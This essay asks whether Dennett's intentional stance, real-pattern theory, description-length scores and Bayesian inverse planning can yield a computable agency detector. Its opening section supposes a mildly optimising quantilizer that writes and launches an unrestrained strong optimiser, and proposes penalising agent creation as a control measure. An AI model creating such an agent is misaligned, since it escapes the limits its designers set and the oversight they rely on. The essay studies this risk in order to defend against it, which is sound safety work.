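# Can predictability as a goal-seeker detect agency? The intentional stance, inverse planning and maximum-entropy scores

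## What is the intentional stance, and why turn it into a detector?

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs to get what it wants. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the idea in a series of papers beginning in 1971, as part of an account of what it is to have a belief. Researchers in AI and cognitive science have since built on this idea with measures that count a system as an agent to the extent that an observer can predict it by assuming it has a goal. These measures take a record of a system's behaviour, or a full description of how it would behave, and produce an agency score, a number meant to measure how well the description "it pursues a goal" fits.

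One reason to want such a score comes from designs for AI systems that optimise only mildly, such as the quantilizer. Its engineer starts from a probability distribution over ordinary actions, for instance those a human worker might take, ranks the actions by how well they serve the task, and has the system pick at random from the best 1 per cent. If an ordinary worker would take a particular disastrous action with probability p, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most 100p. This bound gives little protection against actions that are common but can have large consequences. Writing and launching a program is an ordinary action, and some of the programs that do well at the task may be strong optimisers without any restraint of their own. A quantilizer could therefore create a strong optimiser while itself optimising only mildly.

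A designer might respond by penalising plans that create agents, so that those plans rank lower. This requires a test for what counts as an agent, in terms a machine can compute. Creating a spreadsheet macro should presumably carry no penalty, while creating a program that plans for months towards an open-ended goal should carry a large one. Predictability as a goal-seeker is an attractive candidate for the test because it requires only behaviour, not a settled theory of minds.

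### Three ways to predict a chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) begins with a person playing chess against a computer. The person wants to predict the computer's next move and has several ways to do so.

One way to predict the machine's reply is to take the physical stance, which means starting from its physical state and using the laws of nature to trace the effects of the typed-in move through the circuits. Dennett thought this would work for a computer in principle but would be pointless labour. The physical stance suits simpler things, such as a dropped stone or a pot left on the burner. It is also the only stance from which anyone can predict a malfunction, because using the other two means assuming that the system works.

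An observer who takes the design stance ignores the physics and predicts what a system will do from what its parts are for. Someone who has the program can follow its instructions by hand and work out the reply, provided that nothing breaks. In a later paper, *True Believers* (1981), Dennett made the same point with an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when the clock will ring, though few people can tell by looking whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock were filled with liquid helium, the observer would have to go back to physics to predict what it would do.

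In practice, neither method works for predicting good chess programs. By 1971, Dennett wrote, the best programs were already too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move, given the rules and the aim of checkmate, and expect the machine to play it. This strategy, the intentional stance, assumes that the machine will work as designed and that the design is good, so a prediction can fail because of a weakness in the program or a fault in the hardware.

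In *True Believers*, Dennett's observer first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. The observer then predicts that the system will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. By default, the observer ascribes to the system every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience so far has made available. People's basic desires include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and people also desire whatever they believe to be the best means to these ends. False beliefs and self-destructive desires need a special explanation of how they arose. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises that assumption downward when the system falls short of it.

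The observer works out what the system ought to believe and want, rather than inferring each belief and desire separately from its behaviour, because almost any action fits almost any desire if the beliefs are strange enough. Dennett granted that ascriptions of belief and desire depend on each other in a circle. He grounded both in a creature's needs for survival, the regularities in what it does, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. We cannot appeal to natural selection in the same way for an artefact, so the assumption of good design becomes a guess about the engineer or the training process.

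Downward revision also has a limit. As an observer finds more gaps in a system's reasoning, predictions become harder to make and less definite, because the system's beliefs, desires and actions no longer fit together. Eventually, Dennett wrote, the observer drops the assumption of rationality and predicts from the design stance. A poor reasoner can therefore stop counting as an intentional system even if it pursues a goal. The criterion thus depends partly on competence, meaning how well a system can achieve a goal, and any score built on the stance is likely to depend on it too.

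### What a goal adds to a prediction

The strategy works on a surprising range of things. Dennett includes people, other mammals, clams, thermostats and apple trees. He even includes lightning, which an electrician once described to him as wanting the best way to ground. He could also apply the strategy to the lectern he was speaking at. If the lectern were rational, believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to remain there, it would stay put, and it does.

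If accurate prediction were enough, everything would be an intentional system. Dennett excluded the lectern because the stance adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and whoever ascribed beliefs and desires to it chose them to fit that behavior. The quantity to measure is therefore the improvement in prediction over a baseline. For the lectern, the baseline "furniture stays where it is" already predicts perfectly, so ascribing a goal can't improve the prediction.

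The intentional stance adds a great deal to predictions in chess. A typical position allows very many legal moves, but Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen have any merit. An observer who takes the stance can often identify those few without being able to predict which one the opponent will choose. Predictions about people are similarly coarse. We can be confident that a politician will side with the unions against the party, even though nobody can predict the exact words of the politician's speech.

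Perhaps this advantage only reflects how little humans can compute. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this worry with Dennett by imagining Martians to whom humans are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. The Martians see Wall Street as a swarm of particles and can compute days in advance what the ticker tape will show as the closing Dow Jones average. They need neither the intentional stance nor the design stance. Would humans still count as believers from the Martians' point of view?

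Dennett answered that these Martians would be missing something real. When a broker decides to order 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict the exact motions of the broker's fingers on the telephone and the vibrations of the broker's vocal cords. But indefinitely many other motions, by this broker or someone else, would have had the same effect on the market, and a predictor who sees only particles cannot say what those motions have in common. Dennett compared this to knowing every detail of one spark plug without realizing that various other devices would do the same job in the same socket.

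He then imagined a contest between a Martian and an Earthling who watch Mrs Gardner answer her telephone. They hear her half of the conversation and learn that somebody is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and should pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating many things, including how the car slows at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision. The Earthling's success without these calculations would look like magic to the Martian.

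The contest is convincing evidence that the stance saves computation, because a few overheard sentences replace an enormous calculation. The claim that the Martian misses something is easier to dispute, since its predictions are no less accurate. It could also compute what would have happened if a different broker had dialled with different fingers, and then work through further cases one by one. But it would have no reason to group those cases together, and so no generalisation to carry from one to the next. Dennett pointed to a flaw in the story, which is that a Martian who makes a wager with an Earthling is already treating the Earthling as an agent. He concluded that beings who observe, predict and communicate cannot avoid taking the stance towards themselves.

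### Is predictability enough?

This argument led Dennett to make predictability the sole criterion. A system that the strategy predicts reliably and voluminously is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He kept this view in a handbook chapter, *Intentional Systems Theory* (2009). The philosopher Christian List, in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), quotes Dennett's mature definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance".

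A thermostat is a simple test case for this definition. One can grant it about half a dozen beliefs, for instance that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and even fewer desires. Dennett thought that this already credits it with too much. The same mechanism, connected to other inputs and outputs, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in it is specifically about heat. A designer could add an eye that spots shivering occupants, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the system fits fewer other jobs, and the claim that its states are about the temperature of this room gains content. Dennett insisted that there is no magic moment in the transition from the simple thermostat to a system that really represents its world. On his account, then,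 agency comes in degrees, and a designer needs some other justification for any cutoff.

Another objection is that very capable behaviour can come from simple processing. The philosopher Ned Block defended a doctrine he called psychologism, which holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. He argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two systems could be exactly alike in what they do and what they would do under other conditions, yet differ in their processing so that only one is intelligent. His example is a machine whose programmers have written out in advance the sensible conversations that could take place within an hour. At each turn, the machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the next line. An observer who treats it as a clever speaker will predict it as well as they would predict any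 clever speaker, even though it only looks up strings.

Dennett's reply rests on the size such a machine would need. *True Believers* does not discuss Block's machine, but it makes the general argument. Small increases in what a system must handle tend to multiply its internal complexity, so a brute-force design soon overwhelms the largest and fastest computers. The brain is finite and compact yet somehow avoids this, so Dennett inferred that it must use an economical and extensible scheme of representation. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10^80 strings of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of those strings are nonsense, but an hour of talk runs to thousands of words. Anything that really converses for an hour must therefore contain something better than a lookup table, and reliable success from the intentional stance is good evidence that it does.

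This does not affect Block's claim about concepts, which requires only that the machine could exist, even if nobody could build it. Hanoch Ben-Yami objects to Block on other grounds in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005). He agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processing, shows this. If he is right, Block has not described something that behaves intelligently without being intelligent.

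A more practical weakness of the argument from size, for anyone who wants to build a detector, is that it works only where the range of situations is large. A table for perfect play at noughts and crosses needs a few thousand entries and fits easily on a telephone. An observer can predict much of its play by assuming that it wants to win and knows how, even though the system contains only the table. Dennett had already written in 1971 that because an intentional prediction assumes no particular picture of a system's design, its success cannot confirm any particular picture. The two papers are consistent if the later one is read as a claim about versatile systems. Predictive success rules out the simplest mechanisms when it covers a vast range of situations, but very little when the range is narrow. Whether that success carries over to situations nobody has yet observed is a separate question.

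List also reports the complaint that Dennett's definition makes agency depend largely on the observer, since "useful" always means useful to somebody. Dennett's early work invited this complaint. His first point in *Intentional Systems* was that whether something counts as an intentional system depends on who wants to predict it and by what methods. A thermostat would then be an agent for a householder but only a device for a heating engineer. Ten years later, Dennett said he wanted to discourage this reading. He argued that an observer is free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it would work if adopted is an objective fact.

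That answer is sound, but a detector needs more. How much it helps to assume a goal depends on the predictor's information, its computing power and the alternatives open to it. Until somebody specifies these, the Martian and Mrs Gardner's neighbour will get different numbers for the same household. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on what Dennett's view means for AI safety, accepts this. It recommends that people stop arguing over whether future AI systems will "be agents" and argue instead over how much sense it makes to treat a given system as one, based on the information available. That is a sensible rule for a discussion, but a machine that has to score its own plans will need the predictor specified in full.

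### From a stance to a number

Dennett observed that everyone knows which way a mouse will go when it sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another. To introduce the mathematics, we can leave out the cat and put the mouse in a corridor of nine cells. The mouse starts in cell 1, the cheese is in cell 9, and on each move the mouse can step left or right (a step left from cell 1 leaves it where it is).

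The corridor is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states (here the cells), a set of actions (left and right) and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and the action taken. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, earlier history doesn't affect the next state. Every step succeeds here, so all those probabilities are 0 or 1. The mouse's policy is the rule, which may be random, that gives its action in each state, for example "step right with probability 0.9 in every cell". A utility function represents a goal by giving each outcome a number. Suppose the utility is 100 for reaching the cheese, minus 1 for every move, so the direct route earns 92 and stepping right is always the best action.

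Suppose the mouse reaches the cheese in ten moves, nine to the right and one to the left. The goal hypothesis is that the mouse wants the cheese and takes the best action nine times in ten. The likelihood of this hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed moves, 0.9^9 × 0.1, or about 0.039. We compare this with the likelihood of a null model, which describes the mouse without treating it as an agent. The simplest null model is a coin toss at every step, which gives the same moves a probability of 0.5^10, or about 0.00098. The moves are therefore about 40 times more probable under the goal hypothesis.

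Likelihood ratios multiply across observations, so it is convenient to take their logarithms and add them. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A ratio of 40 is about 3.7 nats, and a ratio of 10 is about 2.3. In the chess example, if a position has thirty legal moves and the intentional stance narrows them to six equally likely ones, a played move that is among the six adds ln(30/6), or about 1.6 nats, of evidence for the intentional stance over a null model of random legal play.

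Entropy measures how unpredictable a policy is even to somebody who knows it. It is the average of −ln p over the policy's own choices, where p is the probability of the action chosen. A mouse that tosses a coin has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69 nats per move, which is the maximum for two actions. One that always steps right has zero entropy, and the nine-in-ten mouse has about 0.33. If the goal hypothesis is true, each move adds, on average, the difference between 0.69 and 0.33, about 0.37 nats, to the evidence for it. Ten moves add 3.7 on average, which matches the total above because the mouse stepped right exactly nine times in ten.

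Several choices in this calculation, including the figure of nine in ten, did not come from Dennett. Taken literally, the intentional stance has the observer expect the rational action. An observer who expected it with certainty would have given the single backward step a probability of zero, so the likelihood of the entire record would also be zero and one slip would have refuted the goal. A detector therefore needs a rule that turns a goal into a probability for every action, including irrational ones. Someone must also decide which goals to try, because a person who may pick the goal after seeing the behaviour can always find one that fits, as in the lectern example.

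The coin toss was also a choice, and it favoured the goal hypothesis. Suppose the rival is instead a mouse with a simple reflex, which steps to the right in every cell and slips one time in ten. This rival gives the ten moves exactly the same probability as the goal hypothesis does, so the evidence falls from 3.7 nats to zero. The two can be told apart by changing the situation. If the cheese is at the left end and the mouse starts in the middle, every step to the left favours the goal over the reflex by a factor of nine, or about 2.2 nats. Dennett used the same method against the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who hoped to predict animals' behaviour from stimuli and bodily responses alone. Suppose a mouse is trained to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose, and the bar is then moved an inch further away. A law about bodily motions implies that the mouse will jab its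 nose into empty air, but anyone who thinks the mouse wants food expects it to take a fifth step.

A badly chosen null model can make even furniture look like an agent. If a lectern stays still for 100 seconds and the null model is a coin toss each second between staying and moving, the hypothesis that the lectern wants to stay put predicts its behavior better by 69 nats. That advantage disappears if the null model is instead that furniture stays where it is.

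A detector also needs a cut-off, and Dennett's scale from the thermostat upwards doesn't supply one. An observer who thought the goal hypothesis and the coin toss equally probable beforehand should, after those ten moves in the corridor, give the goal a probability of about 98 per cent. One who began with odds of 100 to 1 against it should end at about 28 per cent. More data would bring the two together, since 100 moves in the same proportion yield 37 nats, a likelihood ratio of about 10^16. That total measures confidence that the mouse favours the cheese at all, while the average per move, still 0.37 nats, reflects how strongly it does. A designer who penalizes a quantilizer for creating agents has to decide which of the two numbers the penalty should depend on, and how high that number must be before the penalty applies.

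## When is an agent-like pattern really there?

Dennett held that the success of the intentional stance is an objective fact, whether or not anybody adopts it. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) explains what makes it objective, using examples much simpler than minds. Dennett had earlier compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points rather than pieces of matter. One critic objected that centres of gravity are plainly useful fictions, and another that they are plainly real. Dennett thought it more helpful to ask what such an object is good for. The centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost is as well defined as any centre of gravity, but nobody would use it in a scientific theory. An observer who ascribes a goal to a system needs some way to show that the goal is useful in a theory, as a centre of gravity is, and not just well defined, like the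 centre of the lost socks.

### Bar codes and bit maps

Dennett printed six small pictures, frames A to F, all produced by the same program. It prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white, to make a line of five black squares that Dennett named bar code. The program also adds random noise that spoils a fixed share of the dots. In the reprint edited by Bedau and Humphreys, the noise rates are 25 per cent for A and C, 10 for B, 1 for D, 33 for E and 50 for F. The squares in D are nearly perfect, while F looks random because each dot is as likely to be wrong as right.

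Dennett thought that bar code is not present in F, even though the same program made it, because a pattern is by definition something that could in principle be recognised. To make this exact, he asked how many bits it takes to send a frame to somebody. The bit map, which lists every dot in turn, takes 900 bits and works for any frame. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random if nothing much shorter than the series itself will reproduce it. Dennett turned this around and defined a pattern as real if some description of the data takes fewer bits than the bit map, even if nobody ever finds that description.

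For frame D, the shorter description is "bar code, except for these dots", followed by a list. Each dot's number takes 10 bits, so about nine exceptions take about 90 bits. Such a list is too long for frame B, which has about ninety wrong dots, because their numbers alone would take 900 bits. A better code uses the noise rate. If each dot is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the best code for the errors needs an average of H(p) bits per dot, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is the entropy from the corridor example, in bits instead of nats.

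| Frame | Noise rate | Bits to encode the errors | Saving on the 900-bit map |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 73 | 827 |
| B | 10% | 422 | 478 |
| A and C | 25% | 730 | 170 |
| E | 33% | 823 | 77 |
| F | 50% | 900 | 0 |

We must subtract the bits needed to describe bar code itself from the bits it saves. That description takes only a few dozen bits in a suitable language, so bar code is real in A to E. In F, the description takes slightly more bits than it saves.

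Dennett also considered an obvious way to cheat, which is to transmit the single letter "F" and claim to have compressed the whole frame. But the receiver needs a naming scheme that covers every possible frame, and there are 2^900 of them, so in the worst case a name is as long as the bit map. Similarly, an observer who picks a goal after seeing the behaviour must count the bits needed to specify that goal among all the candidates.

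Under this definition, frame F contains a real pattern, although it isn't bar code and no human eye could find it. Computers usually generate "random" noise with a short program, as Dennett pointed out in a footnote, and anyone who had that program and its starting value could reproduce F exactly in far fewer than 900 bits. No general procedure can find the shortest description of every string. An observer who fails to compress a record of behaviour has therefore not shown that the record is patternless.

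Whether people can spot a pattern depends on how the data are presented and on what they already know. Dennett remarked that frame B would look random to us if we saw its bits written as hexadecimal digits. Expert chess players can recall a position from a real game after a glance but do much worse when the pieces are placed at random, while novices find both equally hard. On Dennett's definition, the pattern is in the data even if some observers can't detect it.

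### A chess player made of dots

Dennett used the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Horton Conway, to extend his argument from patterns of dots to beliefs. The game runs on a grid of cells, each either on or off, and time advances in ticks. If exactly two of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is at the next tick. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next tick. Otherwise, it is off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole grid perfectly, so the physical stance never fails here.

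People who play with the grid soon start talking about larger patterns instead of individual cells. A group of five lit cells called a glider travels diagonally across the plane, and another pattern, called an eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Predictions at this level are quick but risky, since stray debris can break either object. One can in principle build a universal Turing machine, a device that can run any program, from such parts. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the game, estimated that a self-reproducing version would need about 10^13 cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across.

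Suppose a universal machine is running a chess program, and somebody who knows this watches the screen. Once they have an interpretation scheme that fixes which configurations count as each chess move, they can work out White's best move and predict the stream of gliders that will encode it. Otherwise they would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. The shortcut can fail if the program plays badly or if debris drifts in, but it saves an enormous amount of calculation. Dennett thought the saving was no greater than the one people make every day when they expect somebody to duck a flying brick.

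The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought beliefs were real only if the pattern visible in behaviour also existed in the brain, as formulae in an inner language, with noise added afterwards. Frames A to F were made in that way, by adding noise to perfect bars. Dennett answered with a second set of frames. He scattered black dots in five blurred clusters, then repeatedly dropped a window three dots high at a random place and gave all the dots in it the colour of the majority. Sharp edges gradually appeared. The result resembles a noisy bar code, but no stage contained clean bars. A careful viewer can still tell the two sets apart, because the edges in the second are more often slightly misplaced. Selection for good design could likewise produce goal-directed behaviour in a system that stores no goal. Dennett would still say that such a system shows a real agent-pattern, because the pattern is in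 what the system does.

### Two observers, no further fact

Suppose Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a frame like E. Jones uses the bar code pattern and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown uses a much more complicated rule that captures some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and he is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. On Dennett's account both patterns are real, because both predict better than chance. Brown may object that only his pattern is real and that Jones sees a mere appearance, but Jones can reply that he predicts quickly, places more bets and is getting just as rich. Which pattern to use depends on how much effort a person can spare and how dangerous the errors are.

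Dennett then applied this to a person, Ella. Brown and Jones each have an account of her beliefs and desires. The accounts agree on most things, but Brown's predicts that she will kill herself and Jones's does not. If she does, Jones attributes it to noise. Dennett denied that this is a special excuse, since Brown did the same when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. An account can still fail outright, for instance when its defender has to claim that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates. But two accounts could both be compact and reliable over the long run and still disagree about crucial cases, and then "nothing deeper would settle the issue". The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thought this comparison understated the disagreement,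 because his two interpreters would bet differently on what Ella will do.

Description length can settle some of these disputes if only total length counts. On a 900-dot frame, Jones needs about 823 bits for his errors, and Brown, with a 5 per cent error rate, needs about 258. Brown's description is therefore shorter overall if his rule takes fewer than about 565 bits more to state than bar code does. But this comparison leaves out the work of calculating with Brown's rule and treats all errors alike, so that a missed suicide counts no more than a missed lobster. Dennett's claim holds because people have good reasons to care about how much work a rule takes and how serious its errors are, so someone building a detector can remove the indeterminacy only by choosing what to count.

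### What would make the agent-pattern real?

Dennett defines a system as showing a real agent-pattern if a description in terms of beliefs and goals is shorter than the bit map of its behaviour. Several philosophers have found this too generous. Engel argued in *Le patternalisme de Dennett* (1995) that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to support realism about the mind, and that Dennett avoided saying exactly how the intentional level relates to the physical ones.

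In *Pattern and Being* (1993), the philosopher John Haugeland asked what makes a pattern an object that somebody can be right or wrong about. Whether an observer has recognised a pattern correctly must depend on the thing itself, or anything the observer called a pattern would be one. But the standards for recognising it correctly come from the larger pattern it belongs to. In chess, for example, nobody can tell that a piece of wood is a rook by examining the wood, because the rules of the game decide what a rook is and what it can do. If the "rook" kept moving diagonally, the observer would have to conclude that it wasn't a rook or that nobody was playing chess. For agents, the standards are those of rationality. On this view, an agent-pattern is real only if the observer holds the system to those standards and would give up the interpretation if the system violated them badly enough. A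 low error rate isn't enough, because a score that only counts errors gives a minor slip the same weight as a flat contradiction.

James Ladyman and Don Ross developed the idea differently in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), a book on the metaphysics of science. They required a real pattern to be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions about cases not yet observed, and indispensable, meaning that no simpler pattern could explain everything it explains. A goal would count as a real pattern only if it predicted the mouse's behaviour in new trials and no simpler description could explain the same behaviour as fully.

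Suñé and Martínez (2019), in *Real patterns and indispensability*, showed that the book's formal definition fails to enforce the second requirement. They imagined joining three random strings of 200 megabytes each end to end, and a dataset made of the joined string written twice. The first of the three strings is a real pattern in that dataset, because it occurs twice and knowing it shortens the description. If it is padded with another 200 megabytes of irrelevant random digits, the padded string is just as informative about the dataset, and nothing shorter than it can reproduce the whole dataset, so it also meets the definition. They fix this by comparing patterns piece by piece. A pattern is dispensable if some simpler pattern already provides all the information it gives about the data. A pattern is real if it is informative about at least one dataset and not dispensable there.

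This gives a sharper test for goals. "The mouse wants cheese and admires opera" predicts the mouse's steps as well as "the mouse wants cheese", so the opera is unnecessary. The desire for cheese is also unnecessary if a simple reflex accounts for the steps equally well. The "at least one dataset" clause is a weak point because, as Suñé and Martínez conceded, someone could make any string count as real by contriving a dataset for it. They asked for data that come from actual research, but didn't settle what qualifies. An experimenter faces the same problem when designing the environments in which a system is to look like an agent.

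Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, added that the Game of Life is misleading in one important respect, because its gliders appear in only one kind of data, the grid. Scientists usually accept an object when different kinds of measurement converge on it. The last doubters about atoms were convinced after independent methods gave matching values for Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. By this standard, a goal inferred only from the mouse's steps left and right is poorly supported. It would be better supported if it also predicted where the mouse looks and how hard it will push a door to get through.

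The interpretation scheme raises another difficulty. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2021), Millhouse noted that Dennett treats high-level models as compressed versions of a system's fine-grained behaviour, and argued that the practice of data science complicates this reading. One might doubt that a goal is such a compression, since nobody could recover a mouse's muscle movements from the short description "It wants the cheese". In *Really Real Patterns* (2022), Millhouse instead proposed that a system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can compute the high-level interpretation from the system itself. The chess player in the Game of Life could meet this condition, because one fixed scheme is enough to read every move off the grid. A scheme for finding a chess game in a candle's flicker would have to list the moves one by one, so it would be as long as the game.

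The most radical reply is that if any pattern is real, then all are. *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister, 2026) argues this in a volume of essays on Dennett's paper. Any dataset is the sum of any pattern you like and a remainder, and scientists routinely split the same data in several ways, treating as noise for one purpose what they treat as signal for another. In measurements of sea level, for example, the Earth's rotation accounts for a bulge of about twenty kilometres at the equator, uneven gravity puts the sea around Iceland some 150 metres above the sea around Sri Lanka, and tides, currents and winds account for smaller differences. Dennett had planned to answer each chapter of the volume but died before he could, according to the University of Arizona's interview with Millhouse, one of its editors (*Real Patterns in Science and Nature*, 2026).

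McAllister then attacked both of the usual criteria, projectibility and economy of description. A pattern is projectible if it fits new data with no more noise than the old, and he saw no reason why any particular noise level should decide what exists. He objected to economy of description because its verdict can change while the structure in the world that produces the pattern stays the same. An experimenter can keep that structure and change the other causes at work until some bogus pattern compresses the data better.

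That last argument is right about verdicts from a single dataset, but McAllister's positive conclusion is much harder to accept. He reasons that because the world causes the data as a whole, some part of the world must cause each additive component. Suppose we subtract the results of dice rolled in another building from the sea levels. The dice results and the remainder are now two components that add up to the original data, yet nothing in the oceans produced the dice results. They appear in the sum only because subtracting them put their negative into the remainder. For an observer who wants to predict, what matters is how many bits it takes to encode the remainder, and subtracting the dice results doesn't reduce that number. If McAllister were right, every goal anyone could write down would pick out a real agent-pattern in every system, and no detector could distinguish one system from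 another.

### A test by description length

We can turn these arguments into a calculation. Suppose a system takes n actions, each a choice between two options, so the bit map takes n bits. A goal hypothesis specifies the better option in each situation, and the system chooses the other option with probability p, independently each time. Encoding the actions using the goal takes the bits needed to state the hypothesis plus nH(p) bits to record the exceptions, where H is the binary entropy function. This is shorter than the bit map if stating the hypothesis takes fewer than n(1 − H(p)) bits.

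Describing the mouse that steps right nine times in ten as a goal-seeker saves 0.531 bits per move. One bit is about 0.69 nats, so this is the same 0.37 nats per move as before. Now we also subtract the bits needed to specify the hypothesis. Naming one goal from a list of about a million takes 20 bits.

| Noise rate | Saving over 100 actions | Actions needed to repay 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.1 bits | 38 |
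| 25% | 18.9 bits | 106 |
| 40% | 2.9 bits | 689 |

The savings are averages, and they leave out the bits needed to encode the noise rate. A common allowance for one estimated rate is half the base-2 logarithm of n, the number of actions, or about 3.3 bits for 100 actions. That is small next to a saving of 53.1 bits, but it would cancel the saving at a noise rate of 40 per cent. The number of bits needed to specify the goal also depends on how many candidate goals there are. If the only candidates are the nine cells of the corridor, specifying one takes 3.2 bits, which is less than the 5.3 bits saved over the ten moves recorded earlier. With a million candidates, it takes about 20 bits, far more than those moves save.

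The table shows that noise delays detection but does not remove the pattern. As long as the noise rate is below one half, each action saves some bits on average, so a long enough record will save more than the fixed number of bits needed to state the goal. The delay can be long, because near one half the saving per action shrinks with the square of the distance from one half. Halving that distance roughly quadruples the number of actions needed, and at 45 per cent noise the 20-bit goal needs about 2,770. This also answers part of McAllister's complaint. His experimenter can hide a pattern by adding noise, but a longer record will reveal it again, provided that the noise is random and not designed to imitate some other pattern.

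However, a goal can beat the bit map and still be a worse description than a simple reflex. Over 100 moves at 10 per cent noise, the 20-bit goal saves a net 33.1 bits. The rival reflex from the corridor, "step right", takes only one bit to choose over "step left", so it saves a net 52.1. Both patterns are real by Dennett's definition, but the goal is dispensable in the sense of Suñé and Martínez. If the cheese is at the left end for half of the moves and the mouse still goes after it, the ranking reverses, because the reflex saves nothing and the goal still saves 33.1 bits. Even then, a slightly longer reflex such as "step towards the smell" might match the goal's predictions with fewer bits. A maze in which the way to the cheese first leads away from the smell would distinguish the two.

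Dennett's chess player raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. It can be described as a collection of gliders, as a machine running a program or as a player trying to win, and each description can be far shorter than a bit map of trillions of cells. To find out whether the description as a player is needed, an observer must compare it with the best mechanical description. That requires a way to list possible mechanisms as well as possible goals, and to measure the description length of each.

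## How does Bayesian inverse planning read goals from behaviour?

To compare the best goal for a system with the best mechanism, an observer needs a list of goals and a way to score each one against the record of the system's behaviour. Bayesian inverse planning, a method developed by cognitive scientists, provides both. A planner takes a goal and a description of the world and computes what to do. Inverse planning runs this calculation backwards, from what somebody did to the goals that would have made it sensible.

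In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed the method as an account of how people understand one another and described it as a precise version of the intentional stance. Their experiments studied human judgement, but the mathematics can be applied to any record of behaviour, so a detector could also use it.

### Running a planner backwards

The planner starts by giving each available action a value, which is minus the expected cost of reaching the goal if the agent takes that action and then carries on efficiently. So that a single slip does not refute the goal, Baker and colleagues made the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value):

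P(action | state, goal) = exp(β × value of that action) / Σ exp(β × value of each available action)

The rationality parameter, β, sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, the agent comes closer to always choosing the best action.

Suppose the mouse in the corridor now starts in cell 5, with cheese in cell 9 and water in cell 1. If it wants the cheese, it needs 4 moves in total if it steps right first and 6 if it steps left first. With β = 1, it steps right with probability 0.88 and left with probability 0.12. The earlier mouse slipped one time in ten wherever it was, but under this rule, mistakes are rarer when they waste more moves. In cell 1, a step left only bumps into the wall and wastes one move instead of two, so its probability rises to 0.27.

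Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into a posterior, which is the probability of each goal given the actions observed:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone has seen the mouse move. Suppose cheese and water are equally likely in advance and the mouse takes two steps to the right. Each step is about 7.4 times as probable if the mouse wants the cheese as if it wants the water, so the posterior for cheese is 0.98. With β = 0.25, the same two steps give only 0.73, because an observer who expects the mouse to make more mistakes learns less from each move. The observer also has to restrict the list of goals beforehand, because any policy is optimal under some cost function (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026, *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*).

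Research on infants supports the assumption that agents take efficient routes. In 1995, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed one-year-olds an animated circle that jumped over a barrier to reach another circle. When the barrier was gone, the infants looked longer at the same jump than at a straight path, which suggests that the needless jump surprised them. Baker and colleagues drew on this study and later ones, in which infants who knew any two of the environment, the action and the goal could infer the third. Liu and Spelke (2016) described the origins of the idea that agents maximise rewards and minimise costs as an open question.

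### Aliens in a maze

Baker and colleagues tested whether people's judgements about goals follow this mathematics. In their first experiment, 16 people from the MIT subject pool watched a small circle move through a maze 17 squares wide and nine high. The letters A, B and C marked the possible goals. The experimenters told participants that the circle was an intelligent alien heading for one of the letters. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The 99 animations differed in the path, the position of C and whether a wall across part of the maze had a gap.

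The researchers compared the ratings with four models. The simplest assumed a single fixed goal, so it could explain a detour only as noise. In another, the goal had a small probability of changing after any step. A third allowed one subgoal on the way to the final goal, as when somebody walks home by way of the post office. The last was a heuristic in which the alien's goal was whatever it had just moved towards.

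In the second experiment, 16 people saw each path up to its last judgement point and were asked which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw one or more complete journeys and predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model and the average human judgement, calculated on cases not used to fit the model's parameters.

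| What people judged | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Latest move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal at the pause | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| The goal at an earlier point | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| The route from a new start | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

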